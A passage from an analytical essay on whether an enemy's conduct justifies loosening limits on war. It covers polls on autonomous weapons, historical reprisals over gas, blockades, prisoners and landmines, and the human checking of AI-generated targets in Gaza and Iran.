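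*AI on the Battlefield* gives stronger evidence because it includes an experiment. In its survey of 2,500 Americans, support for lethal autonomous weapons rose among those who learned that rivals were already developing them, and also among those who learned that allies were. According to the study, this suggests that concern for security can override a taboo. The result for allies doesn't fit that explanation very well, since few Americans feel threatened by an ally's weapons. People may also infer from an ally's decision that the weapons work, or that decent governments find them acceptable. If so, "they do it" persuades partly by making the practice seem normal, and a minister could get some of the same effect by citing an ally.

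### Support for a treaty

In the same study, news of a rival's weapons made people more supportive of building their own, but made no difference to their support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

A University of Maryland survey supports the same conclusion. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 adults read a briefing and then arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. One argument against it was that limits on America and its allies could give an advantage to enemies who used the weapons. Between 60 and 64 percent found the arguments against the treaty convincing, but between 74 and 81 percent found the arguments for it convincing. In the end, 74 percent wanted the United States to work for a treaty with an international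 agency to enforce it, down from 81 percent in 2024, so support may be slipping.

A person can consistently want America to build the weapons if China does and want a treaty that stops both, as a player in a stag hunt would. The polls can't show how many Americans reason this way, because they asked different people, but they suggest that a government can't use the Gallup result as evidence that voters oppose a treaty. The Maryland survey described a treaty with an enforcement agency, which may have reassured people who doubt that China would keep its word.

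### When the type of enemy makes no difference

A preregistered experiment in four countries at first seems to contradict the American results. In *Mind over Metal*, Ondřej Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what they told people about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, a summary from the researchers' own institute, Peace Research Center Prague, reports that information about the risk of error had similar effects in all four countries. The type of enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than the others.

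An earlier American experiment from the same group, *Algorithmic Aversion*, shows how much the risk of error matters. Its 999 participants read one of five versions of a story about a UN-approved operation against insurgents, and chose whether the commander should send a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. Most disliked the autonomous drone at first, but opinion swung quickly towards it when the story said it was even slightly less likely to misidentify the target. Telling people that officers would take responsibility for mistakes made no clear difference, and there was limited evidence that worries about human dignity mattered. This partly answers Carpenter's complaint that nobody had tested humanitarian concerns. They do affect opinion, but they can count for autonomous weapons as well as against them.

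The results are compatible because the studies changed different things. News that a rival is building autonomous weapons changes the consequences of going without them. When the enemy is an aggressive state instead of a terrorist group, the weapon has a different target, but that state may or may not have autonomous weapons. Learning only that the enemy is a state therefore gives people no new reason to fear falling behind. The first kind of information could change opinion a great deal and the second hardly at all.

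The studies also asked about different decisions. Gallup asked whether the United States should develop the weapons, while Rosendorf and colleagues asked about using them in a particular operation. Someone might support buying drones because a neighbouring country has them, and then judge each launch mainly by whether the drone will hit the right target. Judging launches this way would be close to the law, under which the duty to verify a target doesn't depend on who the enemy is.

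The four-country experiment didn't test the form of the argument in which the enemy has broken the rules on how to fight a war. An aggressive state has started a war but hasn't necessarily broken those rules. People might answer differently if they learned that the enemy had sent autonomous drones into a market. The finding of no significant effect also means only that the experiment couldn't distinguish any effect from chance, which doesn't prove that the effect is zero.

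### The nine-country survey

For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from analysing satellite pictures to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

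Of the six uses, the autonomous defence system was rated lowest in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint only in Britain, at 3.89. Across the six uses together, the best predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by a hawkish view of military force. Moral objections to machines making life-and-death decisions barely predicted support for the six uses together, but they did predict opposition to the autonomous defence system.

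Jungherr and colleagues didn't tell respondents that a rival had the weapons, so their survey can't confirm or refute the Gallup result, though it offers a few hints. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia more were more supportive of military AI. The increase was small, about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale from complete trust to complete distrust. Trust in China made no clear difference anywhere, even in Taiwan.

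People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI, which surprised the researchers. One explanation they suggest is that people reason as states do in a security dilemma, and think their own country needs a dangerous technology because other states are building it. Another is that some people think AI is very important, for both good and ill. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, the researchers can't tell which explanation is right. The survey also included no Ukrainians or Russians.

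### Building, deploying and deciding to kill

Wording explains much of the remaining disagreement between polls. The nine-country survey described a defence system that destroys "enemy units", a phrase that doesn't mention killing people. *National Tracking Poll* (2026), commissioned by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked 2,200 American adults in March whether AI weapons should ever decide on their own to take a human life. 29 percent said yes and 57 percent said no. In another American poll, the technology think tank ITIF (2026) found that 49 percent supported researching AI-controlled weapons but not deploying them, and 21 percent favoured deployment. Three-quarters thought AI wasn't yet reliable enough to make life-or-death military decisions without human oversight.

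Some of these answers are likely to change as the technology does, and others may not. In two national surveys, Horowitz and Maxey (2026, *Morally opposed*) found that moral conviction was common but that some attitudes depended on results, especially on whether the weapons would protect civilians. People whose attitudes depended on results could come to support a more accurate drone regardless of what China was doing.

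None of this is much evidence that voters want drones that hunt people. The polls in which mentioning a rival changed the result asked about developing "AI-enabled weapons" or "AI technologies" for war, which would cover a ship's missile defence too. They also stated the rival's progress as a fact. Brookings asked what the United States should do "if we know adversaries already are developing them", a certainty that the analysts of 1960 did not have. A pollster could measure how much this certainty matters by telling some respondents that the rival's weapons definitely exist, and others that the claim rests on a sales brochure or a computer recovered from a wreck.

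## Whether answering in kind has restored restraint in past wars

A government may hope that copying its enemy's conduct will make the enemy stop. The Lieber Code, which Lincoln's government issued to the Union army in 1863, allowed retaliation because a reckless enemy might leave no other protection against "the repetition of barbarous outrage". But it warned that careless retaliation would take both sides "farther and farther from the mitigating rules of regular war" (both passages are quoted in *The Evolution of the Law of Belligerent Reprisals*). In the twentieth century, copying the enemy usually led to more of the same conduct, but one limit held throughout the Second World War, and one dispute over prisoners died down.

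### Gas in the First World War

Germany, France and Britain had all accepted an 1899 declaration against projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. French troops still took tear-gas cartridges to the front in August 1914, and German guns fired shells containing an irritant that October, but both had so little effect that the other side hardly noticed. On 17 April 1915 Germany issued a communiqué accusing the British of using asphyxiating gas near Ypres, in Belgium, although the British had none. Five days later German troops opened nearly 6,000 cylinders of chlorine near Ypres, and the wind carried the gas over the French trenches.

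Germany's defenders said that the Allies had used gas first. They also said that the 1899 Hague declaration covered only projectiles, whereas Germany had released its gas from cylinders. If the cylinders were lawful, Germany's defenders had little need to accuse the Allies. The argument about projectiles also ignored a separate ban on poison in the Hague Regulations of 1907.

Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded a German army, warned before Germany used gas that the Allies would copy the weapon and get more use out of it, because the wind in Flanders usually blows from the west. The high command still went ahead because it wanted something that could drive men out of trenches.

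The British commander in France asked London for gas within days of the German chlorine attack at Ypres in April 1915. Lieutenant-General Charles Fergusson, one of his corps commanders, thought gas cowardly, but said that if Britain could win only by "copying the enemy in his choice of weapons", it must not refuse. At Loos on 25 September, British troops released chlorine from about 5,000 cylinders. In places the wind blew it back, injuring more than 2,000 of their own men and killing seven. Britain was trying to win a battle and did not demand that Germany give up gas, so Loos offers little evidence about whether a proper reprisal, with a warning and an offer to stop, would have worked.

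Germany added phosgene, a deadlier gas, in December 1915 and mustard gas in July 1917, and the Allies followed with both. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers during the war, by the usual estimate. In February 1918 the Red Cross appealed to both sides to stop using gas, and each blamed the other.

### Why the European armies did not use gas in 1939–1945

In September 1939 Britain and France promised to observe the Geneva Protocol's ban on gas if Germany did, and Germany promised the same. Throughout the war, each side suspected the other of preparing to break its word. On 8 June 1943 President Roosevelt cited reports that Axis powers were seriously considering gas. He said the United States would not use it unless its enemies did first, and promised "the fullest possible retaliation" against munition centres, seaports and other military targets throughout the territory of any Axis country that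 used gas. Churchill had given Germany a similar warning in 1942 on behalf of the Soviet Union.

Neither leader had to carry out the threat. Apart from small or disputed incidents, the main European powers did not use gas against each other in battle, although the Nazis used it to murder prisoners on a vast scale in the death camps.

The obvious explanation is fear of retaliation, and some of the best evidence for it is that Germany overestimated the Allies' chemical weapons. German chemists had discovered tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than anything the Allies had, and factories made about 12,000 tons of it. In 1943 an industrial chemist, Otto Ambros, told Hitler that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too, perhaps in larger quantities. The Allies had none, and learned about tabun only as the war ended. Overestimating the enemy's weapons sped up the missile race after 1957, but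 here it seems to have encouraged restraint.

Others think armies had little wish to use gas anyway. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro argued in 1995 that most had never made it part of how they planned to fight. It slowed an advance, since attackers had to cross the ground they had poisoned, and the German army moved most of its supplies with horses, which are hard to protect. Richard Price, another political scientist, gave more weight to the moral stigma that had grown around gas since 1918.

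The stigma against gas can't have been enough by itself to prevent its use. In 1940 British commanders planned to spray mustard gas on the beaches if the Germans landed, which would have made Britain the first to use it. In July 1944, with flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to study drenching German cities with gas. They advised that it would not be decisive and would bring retaliation. Churchill gave way resentfully, complaining that he couldn't overcome "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

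Armies were more willing to use gas against enemies that could not retaliate in kind. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, despite having joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol. Japan used gas repeatedly in China, which had little means of retaliating in kind, but hardly at all against American and British troops. This suggests that fear of retaliation was the main reason for restraint, though it may have been enough only because generals expected to gain so little from using gas. Fear of retaliation explains Germany's restraint in the last months of the Second World War less well. Some Nazi leaders urged Hitler to use the nerve agent tabun when Germany was in ruins and had less to lose, but the army never used it.

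The threat that seems to have worked was made by both sides before anyone had broken the limit. The minister could make the same kind of threat about drones by keeping some in storage and promising not to use them first.

### The blockade and the submarines

At sea, Britain and Germany each claimed to be retaliating. In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area, saying that German ships had been laying mines under neutral flags. It was also stopping food on its way to Germany. On 4 February 1915 Germany announced that its submarines would sink enemy merchant ships in the waters around Britain, in response to what it called an illegal attempt to starve its people. On 11 March Britain ordered that all goods going to or from Germany be stopped, citing the submarine attacks as its reason, and officials called the order a reprisal.

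The United States had proposed that February that Germany stop attacking merchant ships without warning and that Britain, in return, let food through for civilians. Germany wanted raw materials included, and Britain turned the proposal down. Each side thought its own measure did more damage than the other's, so neither had much reason to give it up.

A German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* that May, killing almost 1,200 people, 128 of them American. Germany then restricted submarine attacks, first on passenger liners and in 1916 on merchant ships generally, but it did so in response to American threats, not British retaliation. The restraint lasted until Germany's naval staff calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. Unrestricted attacks resumed on 1 February 1917, and the United States entered the war in April. Britain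 kept up its blockade until July 1919, eight months after the fighting stopped. Historians estimate that the blockade contributed to several hundred thousand German civilian deaths.

The United Nations War Crimes Commission, quoted by Moir, later described reprisals as too often "a convenient cloak for disregarding the laws of war". That description fits this case well. Each government wanted to cut off the other's trade regardless of what the other did, and used the word "reprisal" mainly to explain itself to neutral countries.

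A smaller dispute in the same campaign ended differently, with both sides backing down. In the spring of 1915 Britain held captured submarine crews apart from other prisoners because they had attacked merchant ships. Germany responded by putting 39 British officers in solitary confinement, choosing several from prominent families. By June a new minister, Arthur Balfour, had taken over the Admiralty. Britain moved the submariners back among the ordinary prisoners, and Germany released the officers from solitary. Germany had announced what it wanted, Britain could grant it with a single order, and neither side lost any fighting strength by giving way.

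### The shackling of prisoners in 1942

During the Dieppe raid in August 1942, German troops captured an Allied order to tie prisoners' hands to stop them destroying their papers. Germany threatened to chain the men it had captured in the raid, but dropped the threat when Britain disowned the order. In October, British commandos raided Sark, in the Channel Islands, and the Germans found some of their own men shot dead with their hands bound. Germany said that Britain had broken its word, and on 8 October it shackled 1,376 prisoners from Dieppe, most of them Canadian.

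Britain replied two days later by shackling the same number of German prisoners. Many of them were in Canada, whose government went along reluctantly. At the Bowmanville camp in Ontario, German officers barricaded themselves in and fought the guards. Germany then tripled the number of prisoners it shackled. Both governments were breaking the 1929 convention, which forbade reprisals against prisoners of war.

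Britain matched the number of prisoners Germany had shackled, but this did not make Germany stop. On 12 December, after an appeal from Switzerland, which looked after each side's interests in the other's country, Britain and Canada took the shackles off their prisoners. Germany did not follow, because it wanted a promise that British troops would never bind prisoners on the battlefield, but it did not raise the number again. Over the following months many guards stopped enforcing the order, and some camps let men hang up their chains for most of the day. Germany dropped the measure in November 1943 without announcing it.

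The quarrel ended after one side stopped retaliating and a neutral country gave both a way to talk, which roughly matches the forgiving strategies in the repeated game. It still took more than a year, and it had a far worse consequence. On 18 October 1942 Hitler secretly ordered his forces to kill captured commandos, citing the treatment of German prisoners as part of the reason. The order stayed in force after the shackling ended, and German units murdered dozens of men under it. A secret order could not have been a lawful reprisal, because an enemy can't change its behaviour in response to a threat it hasn't heard.

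### Five states leave the landmine treaty

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty is the closest existing model for the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because an antipersonnel mine is about the simplest weapon that a person's presence can set off. Parties to the treaty may not use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines "under any circumstances", and they can't attach reservations. Russia and the United States never joined.

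Russia has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine since February 2022, according to Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine’s Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025). Five nearby states gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia did so on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). They cited the "security situation in our region". Robert Kolb, a professor of international law in Geneva, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that they feared being at a disadvantage in a war with Russia if only Russia could lay mines.

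This reciprocity argument appeals to necessity and rests on a forecast. None of the five states was at war, and Russia had not violated the treaty because it had never joined. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in, so the danger alone did not determine whether a state left.

Article 20 of the Mine Ban Treaty lets a party leave if it gives notice and explains its reasons in full. The withdrawal takes effect after six months or, if the state is then in an armed conflict, once the conflict ends. The three Baltic states had left by the end of December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in January and February 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

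At least 22 other parties, the ICRC and more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed concern. When the parties met in Geneva in December 2025, some delegations acknowledged the five states' fears, while others denied that mines had enough military value to outweigh the harm. The final report recorded "regret". New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, called this too weak.

### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

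Ukraine, being at war, could not leave in the same way, so its parliament voted, by 299 of the 334 members present, to suspend the treaty from 17 July 2025. Two lawyers at the Ukrainian defence ministry, Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, defend the decision in a personal capacity in the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025). The government had complained that Russia's mines gave the aggressor an "asymmetric advantage". Zavorotko and Plotnikov add that Ukrainians had seen Russian minefields stop Ukraine's offensive, so the claim that mines don't work "simply rings hollow", and that any land Russia took would fill up with unrecorded mines anyway. They also note that Ukraine kept destroying its stockpile after Russia first attacked in 2014, reducing it from about 5.6 million mines in 2015 to 3.4 million in 2020, and that it twice asked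 the other parties for help in dealing with an aggressor outside the treaty but received no response.

Ukraine's case is strong, and stronger than the one the five neighbours could make, but it is less clear whether the law supports it. Ukraine relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. It argued that it had joined the treaty it was suspending on the strength of the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States pledged not to use force against Ukraine.

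Human Rights Watch answers that a state joining a treaty written for wartime must expect to find itself in a war. It adds that the Vienna Convention puts the outbreak of hostilities outside Article 62. This second point is weaker than it seems, because customary law may still answer a question that the Convention leaves open. Kolb, more cautiously, says the test is whether the parties actually foresaw the change, not whether they could have, and that Ukraine may have joined on the unspoken assumption that it would not face a mine-laying enemy alone. But he notes that no international tribunal has accepted a plea of this kind since the Vienna Convention came into force, and that a state must consult the other parties before it suspends anything. He concludes, with some doubt about Article 62, that Ukraine remains bound. Russia's own use of mines doesn't help Ukraine's case, because a state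 outside a treaty can't commit a material breach of it.

Austria, Belgium, Norway and Switzerland sent formal objections, according to Human Rights Watch's *States should protect civilians defend international law* (2025). The December meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation".

Ukraine seems to be using the mines regardless. UN News (2025) reported signs of new Ukrainian use in 2024 and 2025, including mines that drones had apparently dropped. The *Landmine Monitor*, the campaigners' annual survey, found in November 2026 that both armies were using them.

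### Where the landmine ban stands now

The mine ban treaty still has 162 parties, including Lebanon, which joined recently, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). But Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland plan to make millions of mines. In *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, Overton (2026) warns that the Finnish purchase endangers civilians. In December 2025, Pete Hegseth issued a directive rescinding the Biden administration's limits on where American forces may use mines.

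The *Monitor* counted 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, the most in five years. The figure can't be a result of the withdrawals, though their critics cite it, because the first withdrawal took effect four days before the year ended. Half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria.

None of the six governments has offered to give up mines again if Russia does. Ukraine says it will return to the treaty once the military threat is over, so its restraint depends on peace, not on what Russia does with its own mines. Russia has gone on laying mines. The policy was meant to match Russia, and nobody claimed it would make Russia stop, so it would be unfair to call it a failure on that ground.

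For a treaty on autonomous weapons, the order of events matters more than the legal argument. The states closest to the danger left first, and they influenced each other. Zavorotko and Plotnikov call the five withdrawals "arguably the last straw" for Ukraine, which had kept to the treaty, at least officially, for more than three years of full-scale war. The exit rule probably made this worse, because a state that can leave in peacetime but not during a war has a good reason to leave as soon as war looks likely. Negotiators could require two years' notice instead of six months, but stricter exit rules might put states off joining at all, including those on the front line. Kolb says it remains to be seen whether the existing rules will do so.

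### What the statistics add

A few cases can't show what usually happens, and these are famous partly because they went so badly. James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, collected data on wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Each entry covers one state's conduct towards one enemy on one of nine subjects, such as prisoners, bombing, chemical and biological weapons, or the treatment of civilians. *Gaming the Laws of War*, in New Rambler Review, calls his resulting book the most comprehensive study of when the laws of war constrain states.

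In "When Do States Follow the Laws of War?" (2007), Morrow found that a state's compliance tended to track its enemy's, and more closely when both had ratified the relevant treaty. He attributes this to treaties making clear what counts as a violation, so each side knows what it may answer. Ratification also seemed to improve the conduct of democracies, but not of other governments. Compliance was among the best on chemical weapons and among the worst on the treatment of civilians. Morrow's later book, *Order within Anarchy*, adds that compliance was worse where individual soldiers had more opportunity to break the rules, and that violations tended to come early in a war. In *Patterns of Compliance with the Laws of War during the Twentieth Century* (2014), Morrow describes the threat of a response in kind as a backstop for when a state's own self-control fails.

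Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, studied all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that signatories of the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians than non-signatories. This was also true of democracies, and of wars in which both sides had signed. States were most likely to kill civilians in large numbers when doing so looked useful, as in long wars, wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas and wars to seize territory.

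The two findings can both be true, because a treaty can link the two sides' conduct without improving it on average. Suppose that, without a treaty, each side in 100 two-sided wars has a 50% chance of breaking a rule, whatever the other side does. On average, both sides will keep the rule in 25 wars, both will break it in 25, and only one will break it in the other 50. If a treaty makes each side copy the other perfectly, both might keep the rule in 50 wars and both break it in 50. Because each side copies violations as readily as restraint, 100 of the 200 sides still break the rule.

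Morrow did find that joint ratification improved compliance overall, so this can't be the whole explanation. The studies' different subject matter probably explains the rest. Valentino and colleagues looked only at the killing of civilians, where Morrow's own data show the laws of war working badly. They also counted deaths, while Morrow scored compliance, and a state may obey more rules without killing fewer people.

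Neither study proves that retaliation causes restraint. Enemies may behave alike because they are fighting the same kind of war, and a desperate war tends to make both sides cruel. States that intend to behave well may also be more willing to sign treaties. Still, the results fit the cases above. The ban on gas, which held, covered a particular weapon under government control. The submarine war and the blockade were attempts to win by attrition, and Valentino and colleagues would expect the worst conduct in such campaigns.

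### Autonomous weapons and the conditions for restraint

The cases suggest four things that help a limit to survive, or to recover after a breach:

| Case | Clear line? | Visible breach? | Central control? | Little to gain by breaking it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, 1915 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Escalation |
| Gas in Europe, 1939–45 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Limit held |
| Blockade and submarines | No | Mostly | Partly | No | Escalation |
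| Shackling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Escalation, then a slow end |
| Landmines since 2022 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No, say those leaving | Exits and wider use |

Five cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, and the table's neat pattern is slightly suspect when the reader already knows the results. Landmines are a useful check because a very clear rule did not keep the five states in the treaty once they thought they needed the weapon. Restraint is also more likely when the victim can retaliate, which China could not do.

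The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s that "no gas" was a simple rule, whereas "some gas" would have raised endless questions about how much and where. "No autonomous weapons" is less simple because it would also cover a ship's missile defence. "No weapon may choose a person as its target" is much closer to "no gas", but a drone that attacks any moving truck will kill the driver, and the two sides could argue about whether it had chosen a person. Defining a weapon by how it works also leaves room for evasion. The 1899 Hague declaration on gas banned only projectiles that spread it, and in 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders. An army could similarly get round a ban on drones that "select" people by having someone approve a whole trench line from a map and saying that a human had done the selecting.

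Autonomous weapons do worst on the condition that violations be visible, and failing it undermines the threat of retaliation more than failing the others does. A government that can't tell whether the enemy has broken the limit may retaliate for a violation that never happened, or ignore one that did. Everyone at Ypres could see the chlorine, and Swiss inspectors could count the shackled prisoners, but a drone strike looks the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target. Ukrainian investigators in Zaporizhzhia had to rely on unencrypted code in the wreckage to find out which it was, and Russia can easily encrypt that code in future.

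Autonomous weapons could be easier or harder for governments to control than gas was. A general staff had to order gas cylinders and have them dug into the front line over several weeks. A modern army could in principle disable target selection on all its drones with one software update, which is more control than any admiral had over a submarine captain in 1915. But this works only if the army buys and programs its drones centrally. When a brigade can buy cheap guidance modules and install its own software, a government may not know what its drones can do. Morrow's finding about individual violations suggests that a limit would then be hard to keep, even if both governments sincerely meant to keep it.

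Whether the threat of a like response preserves restraint depends heavily on how useful the weapons turn out to be. A government short of pilots and facing an enemy that jams its drones may decide that autonomous weapons that hunt soldiers are too useful to give up, as Ukraine has with mines. Few promises of mutual restraint would then last. If piloted drones controlled by cable work nearly as well, breaking a limit gains little, and the threat may be enough to prevent it. Gas became less tempting after 1915 partly because armies issued masks, trained their men to use them and made surprise harder. Nets, jammers and interceptors could make drone attacks on soldiers less tempting in a similar way. The minister can buy all of these without breaking any limit or giving the neighbour a reason to break one.

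## AI-enabled targeting: whether an enemy's conduct lowers the duty of care

When people approve targets that software proposes, the reciprocity argument is usually about how carefully they have to check. The claim is that an army may check less because the enemy hides among civilians or strikes too quickly for a longer check. An officer can argue this without wanting to copy the enemy; he may condemn Hamas for hiding in a hospital and still give that as his reason for checking less before bombing.

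### What Article 51(8) rules out

Article 51(7) of Additional Protocol I forbids using civilians to shield military objectives. Under Article 51(8), which Crimes of War's *Art. 51* reproduces, a violation "shall not release the Parties to the conflict from their legal obligations" towards civilians. These obligations expressly include the precautions in Article 57, such as verifying that a target is military. The core of these duties is also customary law, so it binds states outside the Protocol, such as Israel, Iran and the United States, whatever an enemy does.

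The enemy's conduct can still change the facts to which a commander applies those rules. The law requires only "feasible" precautions, meaning those practicable in the circumstances, and the military advantage of an attack depends partly on what the enemy is about to do.

Suppose an enemy crew parks a rocket launcher in the yard of a block of flats where thirty people live, and will fire at a town in five minutes. The opposing army would normally phone the residents and give them two hours to leave, but by then the rockets would have landed. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire is also worth more than destroying one in a depot, so the army may accept a greater risk to the residents. It must still confirm that the vehicle is a launcher, choose the weapon that endangers the fewest people, and hold its fire if the expected civilian deaths would be excessive. An officer may not disregard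 the thirty residents because the enemy chose to park there, since under Article 51(8) an enemy's violations do not release the army from its duties to civilians.

If the launcher had broken down in the yard by accident, the first argument would still work, because the army would still have only five minutes and the town would be in the same danger. The officer's argument would fail, because it depends entirely on the enemy's guilt.

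### Whether human shields should count for less

Some lawyers and governments think an enemy's misconduct should count when judging whether an attack is proportionate. The Israeli international lawyer Yoram Dinstein argues that anyone judging whether civilian deaths are excessive must make allowances when the enemy has surrounded a target with civilians. Britain's military manual lets a commander take the enemy's unlawful conduct into account in judging proportionality. In 2015 the Pentagon's law of war manual went further and listed human shields among the people whose deaths would not make an attack disproportionate. The Pentagon removed that provision in 2016. The revised manual treats shields as civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, though a commander may take into account that some of them volunteered.

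The best argument for giving human shields less than full weight is that it gives the enemy less reason to use them in future. Suppose a headquarters is important enough to justify ten civilian deaths but not fifteen. If every shield counts in full, the enemy can protect the building by moving fifteen civilians into it, and so gains from committing a war crime. If each shield counts as half a person, the fifteen count as seven and a half, and the attack can go ahead.

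But, as with reprisals, the people harmed did nothing wrong, at least if the enemy forced them into the building. Counting human shields in full doesn't make a building immune, because an important enough target can still justify the attack.

A lower duty of care would also be hard to apply honestly. According to *Rule 97. Human Shields*, from the ICRC's study of customary law, shielding requires someone to put civilians and military objectives together on purpose, with the specific intent of preventing an attack. A fighter who goes home to sleep near his children may have no such intent. An army that bombs thousands of homes could hardly establish intent in each case and would be tempted to assume it.

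Voluntary human shields are a harder case. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court said that people who freely act as shields out of support for a terrorist organisation take a direct part in hostilities, and so would lose their protection from attack. Critics reply that a person standing on a roof poses no immediate threat. Whichever side is right, small children can't volunteer, and an analyst can't tell from phone records who has volunteered.

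### What Israeli officials said about Gaza

Two systems that the Israeli military used in Gaza became widely known. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other objects for analysts to investigate, while Lavender covers people.

The Israeli military (IDF) told the Guardian in 2024 that Hamas systematically uses civilians as human shields. It also said that Lavender was "simply a database", that analysts had to examine each target independently, and that officers assessed the expected harm of each strike separately. It was therefore claiming to have met the usual duty of care rather than asking for a lower one. IDF (2024), a longer account updated in October 2026, adds that Hamas conceals its fighters and equipment so well that confirming a target often takes "a significant intelligence effort". That is a reason to check more carefully, because a quick look is more likely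 to be wrong when fighters are hard to tell from civilians.

The closest official version of the argument for checking less is a statement the Israeli military gave The New York Times in December 2024. Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, reports that the military acknowledged changing its rules of engagement after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. It said that the scale of the attack, the militants' efforts to hide among civilians, and the tunnels affected "the ability to take feasible precautions in strikes", but that its methods still complied with the law. This argument is legitimate if the facts support it, but the military would have to show which precautions had become impossible and why.

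Israel largely gave up "roof knocking", a small first strike that warns residents to leave. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, telling reporters that the practice was no longer in use "where there is an enemy". Warnings have a military disadvantage, because the target can escape too. Kingsley reports that in 2014 Israel phoned neighbours and used a roof knock before striking the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 Israel bombed a family house he was visiting, without warning, and killed him and 20 of his relatives.

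But warnings had also let targets escape in 2014, and Israel had accepted that. A senior officer told the Times that the leadership changed the rules on 7 October because it believed Israel's existence was at stake. This is an argument from necessity about how much Israel would lose if a target escaped, and it doesn't show that Hamas had made warnings impossible.

### What officers and critics said about Gaza

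The best-known account of careless checking is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham 2024), an investigation for +972 and Local Call that relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who did the work. They said that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, a manual check of several hundred names found that about 90 percent belonged to Hamas, and the army then let officers treat the system's output almost as an order. One officer, identified as B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, enough to confirm that the target was a man. The 20-second check couldn't catch the most common mistake B. described, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

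One of the officers put the argument most bluntly: "In war, there is no time to incriminate every target." By "incriminate" he meant establishing that someone belongs to Hamas. He was defending a practice that the military denies, though critics often quote him as if he were stating Israeli policy. He was also speaking only of junior militants, who he thought weren't worth an analyst's time, and he didn't say that they would escape during a longer check. B. added that on days when targets ran short, officers lowered the score at which Lavender marked someone, because commanders were shouting for more.

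B. also said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument for using the software, but the soldier's anger is also a reason to have someone check the results.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautioned that outsiders couldn't fully verify these claims without access to the systems. The Times investigation later supported part of them. Its reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, and at least eight officers said that the amount of checking varied by unit. Three said that some units treated a listing in Lavender as enough to confirm someone as a militant. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did it. Both accounts may be true, since a hurried unit may not follow a written rule. Human Rights Watch (2024) found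 that four of the military's digital tools in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

There is good evidence that Israel's own decisions set much of the pace of its targeting. Kingsley reports that the air force went through much of its list of vetted targets within days, which put intelligence officers under intense pressure to find more. An order of 7 October had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, even against the lowest-ranking fighters. From November, amid an international outcry and while trying to save ammunition, Israel halved that limit for low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. Hamas was still hiding among civilians in November, so its hiding can't explain why the limit had to be 20 in October.

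In mid-November the air force tried to kill a money changer with links to Islamic Jihad, seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women. There was time to check again, but with so many attacks in progress, officers often didn't.

### What American officials said about Iran

In the 2026 war against Iran, the United States used the Maven Smart System to speed up targeting work that used to pass slowly between staff. In the process Defense One (2026) describes, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, such as schools. A specialist then matches targets with weapons, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the result into orders for pilots. Maven shortens at least some of these stages.

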